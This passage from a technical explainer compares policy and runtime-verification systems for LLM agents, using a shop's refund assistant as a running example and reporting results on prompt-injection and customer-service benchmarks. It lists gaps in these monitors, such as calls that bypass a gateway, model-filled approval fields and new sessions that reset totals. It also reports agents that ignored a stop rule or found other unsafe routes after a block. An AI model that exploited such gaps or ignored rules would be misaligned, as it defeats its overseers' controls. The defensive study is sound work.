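The paper *Cedar* compares the language with Rego and OpenFGA, an open-source language that grants access according to relationships such as "Ana owns this folder". Cedar's designers modeled a file-sharing service, a code-repository site and a to-do list in all three languages, taking the first two from OpenFGA's own examples. For each dataset size, they generated 200 random datasets, sent 500 requests to each and checked that the three engines agreed. By median time, Cedar was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego.

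The speed difference would hardly matter to the shop. In the largest file-sharing test, the median decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar, 219 in OpenFGA and 676 in Rego. Even 676 microseconds is less than a thousandth of a second, while a single model call often takes half a second or more. The test examples also depend heavily on chains of group membership, which Cedar and OpenFGA support directly but which must be computed within the policy in Rego. The refund rules don't involve groups, so Cedar's lead would probably be smaller for them.

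### CEL

CEL, which Google developed, is smaller than the other two. A CEL program is a single expression, such as `amount <= 200`, and the surrounding software determines how the result is used. CEL has no general loops, but it can test the items in a list with `all` or `exists`, and these tests always finish. It also supports regular expressions, so it could search a reply for card numbers. According to AWS, Cedar's text matching is limited to wildcards.

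NVIDIA added CEL checks for tool calls to NeMo Guardrails in 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, a developer attaches an expression to a named tool to test the arguments of one call or the content of one result. This works well for the $200 limit. But the model writes the arguments, so the shop shouldn't trust one called `approved_by_human`. An expression can't enforce Rule 3 because it can't refer to earlier calls.

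The CEL checks run only in IORails, the toolkit's engine without Colang. IORails doesn't accept configurations with a section for dialogue rails, so the toolkit raises an error at startup if a configuration has both that section and a CEL check. This is inconvenient, but safer than silently dropping the check. IORails also generally blocks when a check crashes, unlike Cedar, which skips a `forbid` policy that raises an error.

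| | Cedar | Rego | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a policy | `permit` and `forbid` policies | Logical rules | One expression |
| Result if nothing applies | Deny | Undefined, unless the author sets a default | The surrounding software decides |
| Searching a trace | No; the application has to summarize it | Yes, if the application sends it | Yes in general, but not in NeMo Guardrails |
| Free text | Wildcards | Regular expressions and custom functions | Regular expressions |
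| Calls to outside services | No | Yes | Only through functions the developer adds |
| Equivalence of two policies | Decidable | Undecidable in general | Undecidable in general, but easy for simple comparisons |

### Cedar at Amazon's gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running AI agents. Its gateway sits between an assistant and the remote tools it calls, and AgentCore Policy checks each call against Cedar policies. AgentCore Policy became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once a developer attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. It can't block calls that bypass the gateway, and because the policies apply only to tool calls, they can't stop the assistant from giving legal advice in a reply. Developers can add their own Lambda functions to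 the gateway for checks that Cedar can't express.

The gateway also uses the policies when the assistant requests the list of tools. It leaves out any tool that the policies would always deny, much as `available when` hides a tool in Agent Script.

When a developer attaches new policies, AWS runs Cedar's analysis on the whole set and rejects the set if the analysis finds a likely mistake. In one example, a `permit` allows gold customers refunds under $100, but a `forbid` blocks gold and platinum customers from refunds under $500, so the `permit` has no effect. AWS applies the same analysis to policies that a language model drafts from English.

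Rule 3 is awkward to enforce here with Cedar alone. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a policy can read a tool's arguments and the claims in the user's login token. An `identityVerified` argument would be unreliable because the model would fill it in. The model can't alter a login claim, but a token issued at login can't record an identity check that happens later in the chat. The shop would have to issue a new token after the check or require customers to log in first.

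AWS has since added a way for the gateway to keep the history. In August 2026 it released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar with conditions on earlier events. Adapting an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, the shop could write Rule 3 like this:

```text
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"verify_customer"::response{
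      eventResource: resource,
      output.verified: true
    }
};
```

This permits a refund only if an identity check succeeded during the past hour. AgentCore records the tool calls and their results. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the engine turns the temporal condition into a context field, fills it from the recorded events and then calls Cedar for a decision. Cedar still receives the history as an attribute, but the shop no longer has to write the code that sets it. Another of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned, which is the kind of comparison Rule 4 requires.

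Dogwood can also add up amounts, but the result depends on which events the policy counts. In an AWS example that InfoQ reports, an agent makes three transfers of $2,000 at once under a $5,000 cap. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet. A policy that adds up requests denies the third. Rule 3, however, needs to count completed events, since a request for an identity check doesn't show that the customer passed it.

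The history covers one session, and the calling software supplies the session's ID. Starting a new session is safe for Rule 3, because the history is then empty and the customer has to verify again. But it also resets any running total, so a customer able to start new sessions could get another $200 each time.

Policy sets with temporal conditions also lose Cedar's formal analysis, and according to InfoQ, this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. With plain Cedar, the shop can prove what its policies allow but has to trust its own code to report the identity check. If the shop uses Dogwood, AWS's engine keeps the history, but the shop can't run the proofs. A future tool could perhaps recover some of those proofs by treating the history field as a value that might be true or false.

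## How do formal specifications check a conversation?

Dogwood's conditions on earlier events are a recent example of runtime verification, which researchers have applied to web services and other communicating programs since the early 2000s. Engineers describe correct behavior in a formal language, and a monitor compares the running program with this specification. Because the specification is separate from the program, the monitor can detect mistakes in a dialogue script as well as bad choices by a model.

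### A protocol for a factory chatbot

Gatti and colleagues developed RV4Chatbot, a framework for runtime verification of intent-based chatbots. The developer writes an interaction protocol that defines the allowed sequences of user messages and chatbot actions. While the chatbot runs, an added component sends a monitor each intent that the classifier recognizes, and then each action that the chatbot has chosen but not yet performed. If the monitor returns "false" for either, the chatbot explains the problem to the user and waits for another message.

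The Rasa version doesn't fully follow this design. Rasa's older toolkit chooses actions through ranked components called policies, so Gatti and colleagues added the monitor as another policy, which took 150 lines of code and three lines of configuration. But this policy can stop the chatbot only after a wrong action has occurred. They accepted this limitation to make the monitor easy to install. It would be a serious weakness for the refund assistant, because the monitor would report an unverified refund just after the shop had paid it.

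Google's Dialogflow required more work. A 190-line script reads an exported chatbot and generates a go-between program, which receives every message. The go-between queries the monitor before it sends a reply or performs an action, so it can prevent a violation. It also has to reproduce the original chatbot's flow, so developers have one more program that could contain errors.

The factory chatbot's specification is written in RML, a monitoring language more expressive than temporal logic. One property forbids placing an object where the user has already put one. For example, after the user adds a robot at position (3, 5) and the chatbot confirms it, the protocol allows no further request to add anything there. The printed formula doesn't mention removals, so it would apparently also reject a request to add a robot at a position the user had since cleared.

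To measure the overhead, the researchers sent 12 requests to add or remove tables, boxes and robots. They did this with no monitor, with a dummy monitor that always returned "true", and with the real one. Response times were about the same in all three cases, and the researchers call the overhead negligible. The test was small, with three intents and a simple script instead of the simulated factory.

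Their only statement on accuracy is that the monitor "always works as expected". The classifier is probably the weaker part, since the monitor receives the classifier's intents rather than the user's words. Another property requires the classifier's confidence to exceed 60%, but the classifier can still be wrong above that threshold.

A protocol can also cover the user's side of the conversation. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that helps hospital staff allocate beds. A monitor detects when a user changes the subject before the assistant has finished checking a proposed allocation, and warns the programs involved.

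### Rule 3 as an automaton

The one-line formula for Rule 3 given earlier looks back from a refund to an identity check. An equivalent formula looks forward from the start of the conversation:

```text
(not refund until verified) or (always not refund)
```

The first half forbids refunds until a check succeeds. The second half allows conversations that never include a refund, even if no check happens. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a formula of this form for "refund only after a policy check".

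To turn the formula into an automaton, one works out what it still requires after each event. There are only three possibilities, which match the monitor's verdicts of inconclusive, true and false, and they become the automaton's states:

| State | After a successful check | After a refund call | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Verified | Violated | Waiting |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
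| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here is the automaton on a conversation that breaks the rule:

| | Event | State afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for $140 back for a broken blender | Waiting |
| 2 | The assistant calls `verify_customer` | Waiting |
| 3 | The tool returns "no match" | Waiting |
| 4 | The customer mentions having shopped there for years | Waiting |
| 5 | The assistant calls `issue_refund` for $140 | Violated |

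The result depends on how the developer defines "verified". In Xiao and colleagues' published formula, the corresponding predicate becomes true as soon as the assistant calls the checking tool. With that definition, the second event would move the automaton to "verified", and the refund would go through despite the failed check. Their system also has a predicate that tests a tool's result, and Rule 3 needs that one. A reviewer who reads only the formula can't tell which predicate the developer used.

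### Checking every path before launch

A monitor finds a missing identity check only when a customer's conversation reaches it. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, look for such gaps before launch. Their tool works on assistants that developers build as a graph, with steps such as model calls, tool calls and human reviews, and arrows showing which step can follow which. It extracts the graph automatically from four common toolkits, including LangGraph and CrewAI, and runs six checks:

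- The entry leads to every exit.
- Every step that the assistant can reach leads to some exit.
- No step other than an exit is a dead end.
- Every arrow out of a branching step has a condition.
- The graph contains a human review.
- Every tool step declares its tools.

When a check fails, the tool can usually show a path to the problem. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step to an email assistant but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so ordinary emails silently stop there. Testing would reveal this only if someone tested an ordinary email.

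A stricter version of the human-review check tests whether any path reaches a sensitive tool without going through a human step. It removes the human steps from the graph and searches for a remaining route. This check would suit Rule 2 poorly, because the shop wants refunds of up to $200 to go through without human review. The check ignores the conditions on arrows, so it would report that legitimate route as a gap. The shop could avoid the false alarm by using separate tools for small and large refunds.

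In LangGraph, the tool identifies human steps by looking for "human" in their names. It would therefore mistake a step called `manager_approval` for a model call. It would presumably also count a step called `human_readable_receipt` as human review, which is worse because it could hide a missing review.

Agentproof also has a small temporal language with seven forms:

- `G !a`: a never happens.
- `a -> F b`: after a, b has to happen before a happens again.
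- `a U b`: every event has to be an a until b happens.
- `a -> F[<=k] b`: after a, b has to happen within k steps.
- `a -> F b -> F c`: after a, first b and then c have to happen before a happens again.
- `(x) AND (y)`: both rules have to hold.
- `(x) OR (y)`: at least one rule has to hold.

The tool compiles each policy into an automaton. It then explores every pair of graph step and automaton state that a path can reach, and reports a violation if any pair includes a forbidden state. This is practical because the number of pairs is at most the number of steps times the number of states. In the paper's tests, it never exceeded 24.

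Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies, on subjects such as privacy and software deployment, and found that all 15 fit the seven forms. This is weak evidence that the language is sufficient. The researchers acknowledge that they designed both the language and the policies, so they were unlikely to propose a rule that didn't fit. They also chose the policies so that every form appeared at least once.

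At least one policy seems to fit only because its formula is weaker than its name suggests. "Deploy approval" is written as `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which puts the approval after the deployment. The automaton reports a violation only when a second deployment arrives without an approval in between, so a single deployment that nobody ever approves would pass.

Rule 3 doesn't fit directly either. It requires "no refund until a successful check", but the grammar doesn't allow "not" inside `U` and has no operators for the past. At runtime, the shop's own code could tag every event except refunds as `not_refund`, and the shop could then write `not_refund U identity_verified`. Part of the rule would then be in the tagging code.

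The tool's other results also come from material that its designers wrote. They built 18 workflows, some with deliberate defects, and found that five had structural defects and ten lacked human review. This shows that the checks work, but not how common such defects are. The checks are fast enough, taking about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps, but they are useful only if the graph restricts the assistant. If a model can call any tool at any time, the graph contains every order of calls, including the forbidden ones.

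### One solver query per rule

VIGIL checks what an agent does, and it can require that two events concern the same thing. Li and colleagues built it for agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that often come with rules in plain English.

VIGIL first converts each tool call into a typed event with an action, named arguments, a success or error status, and a record of the output. An agent might read a file with a shell command or a special tool, but both become the same kind of event, so one rule covers them. VIGIL then treats the record of events as complete, so if it contains no identity check, the check counts as not having happened.

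A language model translates the English rules into statements. Six ready-made forms cover common requirements, such as "never", "only after" and "followed within a certain number of events". A variable can link two events, which would let the shop write a version of Rule 3 that still works if a second customer takes over the chat. In words, the statement would be:

```text
issue_refund(customer = x)
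  only after verify_customer(customer = x) with output "verified"
```

Suppose the assistant verifies Ana and then tries to refund Ben. VIGIL gives an SMT solver the recorded facts and the requirement that an earlier event verified Ben. They contain no such event, so the solver finds a contradiction and VIGIL blocks the refund. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that conflict with the facts, which identifies the refund to Ben as the problem.

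Every value in the trace is already known, so an ordinary program could evaluate the same conditions. The solver's main practical benefit is probably this explanation. The language has no "less than" comparison between two events, so it can't directly express the part of Rule 4 that caps a refund at the amount paid.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule:

| | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80 harmless runs) |
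|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Judge model that read the whole run | 48 | 5 |

These runs contained many violations that depend on earlier events, which VIGIL is designed to detect. On a prompt-injection benchmark, where a single call often reveals the problem, the judge model and VIGIL performed almost equally well.

VIGIL's mistakes came from the steps before the solver. In one missed violation, a script created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check before the deletion, but the trace recorded the whole script as one call. In one false alarm, the language model left the word "bulk" out of a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged a user who was moving a single appointment.

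The researchers also ran published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks 216 times, with harmless stand-ins for external commands. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. One Databricks skill tells the agent to stop if a command-line program is missing or too old. The agent checked the version, didn't get the required answer, and continued anyway. NVIDIA's rules themselves had a gap, because they didn't limit how often an agent could resubmit a failed job to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

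A check took 4.4 seconds on average. The solver needed about 0.3 seconds, and the language model took nearly all the rest to write the rules in the vocabulary of that particular run. Developers could save and reuse the rules, which would be faster and would let a person review them before they block anything.

### What happens after a block

A blocked agent may give up or try something else that is unsafe. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and note that the evidence for it comes from a single study.

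In tests by Xiao and colleagues, enforcing rules barely reduced the completion of permitted tasks. They write rules as contracts, which pair a requirement on the agent with an assumption about its surroundings, such as that the policy service supplies valid data. When a contract blocks a call, the agent receives an explanation and sometimes a suggested next step. They tested the contracts on tasks from seven customer-service settings, including a bank and an online market, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The share of forbidden tasks blocked rose from 32% to 98%, while the completion of permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%. A second model that judged every call also blocked 98%, but it cut the completion of permitted tasks to 24%.

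The benchmark favors contracts because it supplies its procedures in a structured form that the researchers could compile. When they replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from many models, the contracts caught only about 75%. The researchers attribute nearly all the misses to requirements that the contracts didn't cover.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on guidance. Its system translates a company manual into temporal logic and separate constraints on tool arguments. It treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment determines the results. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, if every refund requires an email confirmation and the customer has no email address, issuing the refund is unsafe. The system also tracks unfinished duties, suggests calls that would fulfill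 them, and normally doesn't let the agent finish while any remain.

On 57 retail tasks adapted from *τ²-Bench*, the share GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 21% to 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose from 23% to 26%, which is within the margin of error. Both models still failed most tasks at least once. Anand and colleagues say their system isn't suitable for tasks that require interaction with people, so the shop couldn't yet use it for a live chat.

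### Checking an answer against a policy document

An assistant can follow every procedure and still tell a customer something false. Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, compare an assistant's statements with logical rules drawn from a company's documents. AWS's announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules, but AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* limits the mathematical guarantee to the second of two steps.

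Before either step, the developer uploads a document, and the service extracts rules and variables from it. The shop's return policy might become:

```text
(=> (<= daysSinceDelivery 30) canReturn)
(=> (> daysSinceDelivery 30) (not canReturn))
```

The arrow means "implies". Suppose a customer writes that a toaster arrived six weeks ago, and the assistant answers that the customer can still return it. In the first step, several language models independently translate this exchange into a premise, `daysSinceDelivery = 42`, and a claim, `canReturn = true`. In the second step, an SMT solver checks them against the rules. The claim contradicts the second rule, so the result is INVALID.

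If the toaster had arrived ten days ago, the result would be VALID. If the customer hadn't mentioned a date, it would be SATISFIABLE, meaning the answer is right under some conditions and wrong under others. The assistant could then ask when the toaster arrived.

The solver can't correct a bad translation. The service measures how many of the models agree and flags the exchange as ambiguous if too few do, but the models could all make the same mistake. If the customer had counted six weeks from the order date, every model might still record 42 days since delivery.

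According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the checks also only return findings and don't block anything themselves. The application's code determines what happens next. Some ways of calling a model require the developer to mark the text for checking. If the developer forgets, the check doesn't run, and the request still succeeds without an error.

A VALID result covers only the claims that the models translated. Suppose the assistant writes, "You have 30 days to return it, and you would probably win in small claims court." The claim about returns matches the policy. The prediction about court breaks Rule 5, but no variable represents it. The service would probably report one valid finding and one untranslated passage. AWS's sample code picks the most serious finding and ranks untranslated text as the least serious, so it would return "valid" for the whole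 answer. AWS does advise developers to treat untranslated text as a warning.

The rules have no operators for "before" or "after", so they can't directly express Rule 3. The shop could add an `identityVerified` variable and a rule that any announced refund requires it. But the models would take its value from the text they receive, so a customer might satisfy the rule just by claiming to be verified, as with Colang's `...` operator. The tool may also have already paid the refund by the time the assistant announces it. The automaton for Rule 3 reads the result of the identity check and can stop the payment, but it can't detect a wrong answer about the return period.

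## What is gained when rules can follow data from step to step?

Rule 4 allows refunds only to the payment method found in the order lookup, and never for more than was paid, so it needs a language with stored values. A rule covering everything derived from an untrusted document needs recursion. Two systems from 2026, Sapien and FORGE, have these features and check tool calls before they run. Each system's own evaluation measured how such rules affect both attacks and ordinary tasks.

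### Rule 4 in Sapien

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system, developed mainly at Google, whose policies are regular expressions over tool calls instead of letters. The shop could write Rule 4 like this:

```text
lookup_order* . lookup_order@order . lookup_order* .
issue_refund(method=PREDICATE(same_method),
             amount=PREDICATE(not_too_much))

def same_method(method):
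    return method == order.result["method"]

def not_too_much(amount):
    return amount <= order.result["paid"]
```

A dot means "then", and a star means "any number of times". The suffix `@order` stores one lookup, including its result, under the name `order`. The two Python functions compare the refund with that stored lookup.

The expression has to cover everything the assistant may do, because the engine blocks any call that doesn't fit. To include Rule 3, the shop could put `verify_customer` at the front, but it would also have to store the result and test it in one of the functions, because a failed check would otherwise satisfy the rule.

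Sapien compiles the expression into an automaton, which here has three main states: "choosing" (no order stored yet), "ready" (one order stored) and "finished" (refund paid). If a customer has two orders, the engine can't know after a lookup which of them the refund will be for. It therefore keeps every possibility, each consisting of a state and the values stored on the way there:

| Proposed call | Outcome | Possibilities afterward |
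|---|---|---|
| Look up order 1042 | "$140, paid by Visa" | Choosing; ready with 1042 |
| Look up order 1043 | "$60, paid by gift card" | Choosing; ready with 1042; ready with 1043 |
| Refund $140 to the gift card | Blocked | No change |
| Refund $140 to the Visa | Allowed | Finished with 1042 |
| Refund $140 to the Visa again | Blocked | No change |

The engine blocks the first refund because it fits neither order. The customer paid for order 1042 by Visa, and order 1043 cost only $60. A simpler policy might collect all the lookups in a list and check the method and the amount separately. It would allow this refund, since one order has the right method and the other has a high enough amount. This mistake is easy to make because each Sapien predicate receives only one argument of the call.

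A policy can also contain a gap for a model to fill in during the run. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to process the returns on today's list. Nobody can name the orders in advance, so a policy without gaps would have to permit refunds on any order. With Sapien, the policy can at first permit only reading the list. A model then writes the rest of the policy from the list, so if somebody has tampered with the list, that part will be wrong too.

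Finally, a predicate can ask a judge model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a certain document. The judge is given only the texts it has to compare. A wrong yes can't allow any other tool or recipient, because the rest of the policy still applies. Sapien doesn't check the assistant's final reply, which isn't a tool call, so it mostly can't enforce Rule 5 (no legal advice).

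Normally, a model writes a new Sapien policy for each task based on the user's request, which the system treats as trusted. That suits a personal assistant. In the shop, however, the user is the customer, and a customer who asked for a refund to somebody else's card might get a policy that permits it, so the shop would have to write Rule 4 itself.

### A test that assumes the worst

Security tests usually plant attacks and count how often they succeed, so a good score may be due to the model's own resistance. To measure the policy alone, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already fully controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They counted every judge check as passed. If attacker-controlled data was used to fill a gap in the policy, they assumed that the new part permitted everything. They trusted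 the initial policy, however, because the model that writes it sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions.

The researchers compared Sapien with a list of allowed tools, which a model also wrote for each task. They used two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in settings such as banking and travel, and Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. Toolathlon doesn't include attacks, so the researchers wrote attacker goals that use the same tools and data as the task itself.

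| | Attack cases per model | Blocked by the list of tools | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 of the tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien roughly halved the attacks that remain possible on both benchmarks, from 13.6% to 6.6% on AgentDojo and from 67.6% to 35.4% on Toolathlon. The improvement looks much larger on Toolathlon mainly because the list of tools does so badly there. A list can stop an attack only if the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't.

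More expressive rules probably wouldn't stop most of the remaining attacks. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of these attacks depended on meaning, typically the content of a message or file that the agent was allowed to write. In practice, a real judge model would catch some of them. On Toolathlon, 16% of the remaining attacks were possible because the policies were looser than the language allows, compared with about 2% on AgentDojo.

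Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model. With the list of tools, they completed up to two fewer. On the smaller Toolathlon set, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 attempts with Sapien and 45 without any policy. Failures often came from wrong guesses about data. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

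On Toolathlon, agents completed more tasks with Sapien than with the list of tools. A list has to permit a tool for every purpose or not at all, so the model that writes the list tends to leave out risky tools. In an AgentDojo task based on an emailed to-do list, it left out the email tool, so the agent couldn't send a reply that the to-do list required. Sapien's policy allowed an email only to the sender of the to-do list.

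Sapien is slow, though. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with it and 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. Writing the policy took about two-thirds of the total time, while a check without a judge model took less than a millisecond. A shop that wrote its rules once would avoid most of the delay.

### A graph of what may have influenced what

FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems*, records events in a graph rather than a list. A link between two events means that the earlier one may have influenced the later one. The rules are in Datalog, the logical language from which Rego developed, and unlike Rego's they can be recursive. Adapting one of the paper's policies, the shop could forbid refunds based on anything derived from a customer's file:

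```text
Untrusted(e) :- ToolResult(e, "read_customer_file", _).
Untrusted(e) :- Depends(e, earlier), Untrusted(earlier).

Deny(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "issue_refund"),
           Current(e), Untrusted(e).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and `Current(e)` selects the message that requested the refund. If the contents of a customer's PDF reach a refund request through a summary and a table, the first line marks the contents as untrusted. The second line then marks the summary, the table and finally the request, so the last rule blocks the refund.

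FORGE can't observe which parts of a conversation a model used, so it assumes that each message depends on everything in the model's context. This avoids missing an influence, but it makes the rule above block too much. Once the assistant has read a customer's PDF, the engine will block every later refund in that conversation, even a correct one to the Visa in the order record.

A more precise policy can examine where each argument came from. Palumbo and colleagues wrote one that, roughly, lets an agent make a payment after reading untrusted text if the user asked for that kind of action and the recipient appears in the user's request or in trusted records. A function outside the Datalog rules decides what the user asked for. Under a similar policy, the shop's assistant could read the PDF and still refund the Visa if the shop listed its order records as trusted.

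The graph is also useful for rules that don't involve untrusted text. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent may not publish its work until a security scan has passed for every edit. A scan counts only if it comes after the edit in the graph. A rule that only required a scan before publishing would let the agent scan first, then edit and publish the unscanned changes.

FORGE guarantees that no action the policy denies will run, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. The first condition fails if, for example, a tool opens a network connection that FORGE doesn't monitor. The second fails if the graph lacks a link, because the engine may then treat untrusted data as clean. Similar conditions apply to the proofs by Sankar and colleagues. FORGE's guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in the policy itself.

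### FORGE in customer service

Blocking calls can help an agent complete its task if following the policy is part of the task. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on the airline and retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as agents. All the agents had the company's policy in English. Each model tried each task four times with FORGE enforcing a Datalog version of the policy and four times without FORGE.

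In the table, a pair is one task attempted by one model. The researchers sorted the pairs by whether FORGE blocked any call in the four runs with enforcement.

| | Pairs | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, all | 150 | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline, some call blocked | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, no call blocked | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Retail, all | 342 | 86.3% | 87.4% |
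| Retail, some call blocked | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retail, no call blocked | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

The whole gain came from pairs in which FORGE intervened. This is good evidence that enforcement caused it, especially since sorting pairs by mistakes in the enforced runs should, if anything, make those runs look worse. The benefit depended on the model. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

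Some of the blocked calls were violations that Rule 4 is meant to prevent. In retail, 24 of the 153 blocked calls gave the wrong refund destination. Agents usually recovered from a block, and 108 of the 131 retail runs with a block still succeeded.

These success rates don't measure compliance, because the benchmark mostly scores the final state of the database. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up product information before authenticating the customer, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those runs got full marks. Enforcement may therefore be worth more than the one-point gain in retail suggests.

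### The price of stopping attacks

FORGE's results on AgentDojo are less favorable. The agent was GPT-4o, a much older model, and the baseline already included a simple defense that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. The table shows how adding to that baseline changed the results.

| Added defense | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
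|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of allowed tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, judging the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, judging each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Even 0.9% is an overestimate, because the benchmark counts some attacks as successful although FORGE blocked them. Without these, the rate is 0.2%, and all the remaining successes were in the agent's final reply, which FORGE didn't check.

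But the more precise policy also prevented about a quarter of the ordinary tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. If one task in 100 were attacked, then for every 10,000 tasks the policy would stop about 13 attacks and cause about 2,100 ordinary tasks to fail. Compared with the list of tools, it would stop about two more attacks and cause almost 1,100 more failures. A bank might accept this trade-off for large transfers, but the shop probably wouldn't for returns.

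Sapien lost much less on the same benchmark, which suggests that expressive rules don't have to cause such large losses. However, Sapien used newer models and a separate policy for each task, whereas FORGE applied one fixed policy to all tasks. The two systems' attack rates aren't comparable, because Tiffany and colleagues counted attacks that a policy would permit if the agent were fully hijacked, while Palumbo and colleagues counted attacks that worked on a real agent.

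### What else changed besides the language

None of these experiments changes only the language. The list of tools in the Sapien comparison can't refer to arguments, so it is weaker than even a language that tests one event at a time. For example, if a user asks the assistant to email Alice, a policy that permits emails only to her address would stop many attacks that a list of tools lets through, and it needs no memory of earlier events. The comparison didn't include such a policy, so some unknown part of Sapien's advantage comes from checking arguments rather than from following data between steps.

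The same model wrote both kinds of policy, but for Sapien it also criticized and corrected its draft in a second call. Feedback differed too, since an agent under Sapien sees the code of any predicate that rejected its call. This feedback can affect how many tasks the agent completes, but not the worst-case results, where a hijacked agent tries whatever the policy permits.

The *τ²-Bench* experiment compared enforcement with no enforcement, so it shows that FORGE helped, but not whether a simpler language would have helped less. The retail rules printed in the paper mostly compare a call with earlier messages or results, such as the order's original payment method. Most of these rules could probably be written in a language with stored values and no recursion.

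Sankar and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of feedback. On the same benchmark, with one policy and five fairly small models, agents completed 68.9% of tasks when told only that a blocked call hadn't run, and 70.9% when also told which rule it broke and given a hint. This difference could be due to chance, but the explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Without any guardrail, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks, so enforcement didn't improve success here as it did with FORGE. The results may differ because larger models are better at using explanations, or because the two sets of rules differ in quality.

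The clearest evidence that a policy's author affects the results comes from the two FORGE policies on AgentDojo. Both used the same engine, language and agent, and their attack rates were similar, but the agent completed 29 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks under one policy than under the other. At least in this case, the choice of rules mattered a great deal even with a very expressive language.

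A much weaker language can also score well if a model supplies the right predicates. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used a model to describe each proposed call with five attributes, such as whether the user's request justifies the arguments. A short, fixed list of rules then allowed or denied the call. In tests on AgentDojo and an extension of it, no malicious call went through. But this result depends on the model that assigns the attributes. Three of the five involve the proposed call, and if an attacker could control them, as Tiffany and colleagues' test would assume, the rules would probably stop very little. Sapien would still enforce its order of steps and its comparisons with stored values.

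### A drawback of rules with memory

Rules that keep track of earlier calls are harder to change safely. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes another language that can store a looked-up value and require a later call to use it. The language also has permissions that calls use up, and widening one can block a call that used to work.

Suppose the shop grants two single-use permissions, and the engine tries them in order. The first covers a refund on order 1043 and the second covers one on order 1042, so the assistant can refund 1042 and then 1043. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either order. Refunding 1042 now uses up the first permission, and the second doesn't cover 1043, so the engine blocks the refund on 1043. The assistant can also now refund 1042 twice. A reviewer who looked only at the edited line would probably expect neither effect.

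Sapien would avoid the blocked refund because its engine would keep track of both permissions the first refund could have used, but it would still allow the double refund.

Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker, with proofs in Lean, that determines whether revised rules still allow every sequence of calls that the old rules allowed. They wrote 51 revisions to test it, and it approved all 21 that met this condition and none of the other 30. But it doesn't check for new dangers. If the shop raised a limit from one refund to two, the checker would approve the change, since every conversation that worked before would still work.

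## Where does safety logic go when the language cannot hold it?

Sapien and FORGE can follow data from one tool call to the next, but both still leave some decisions to Python functions and judge models. The other guardrail languages have similar ways to hand off decisions. An example that NVIDIA's researchers published in full shows how much of a rule can be left outside the language.

### One moderation check, line by line

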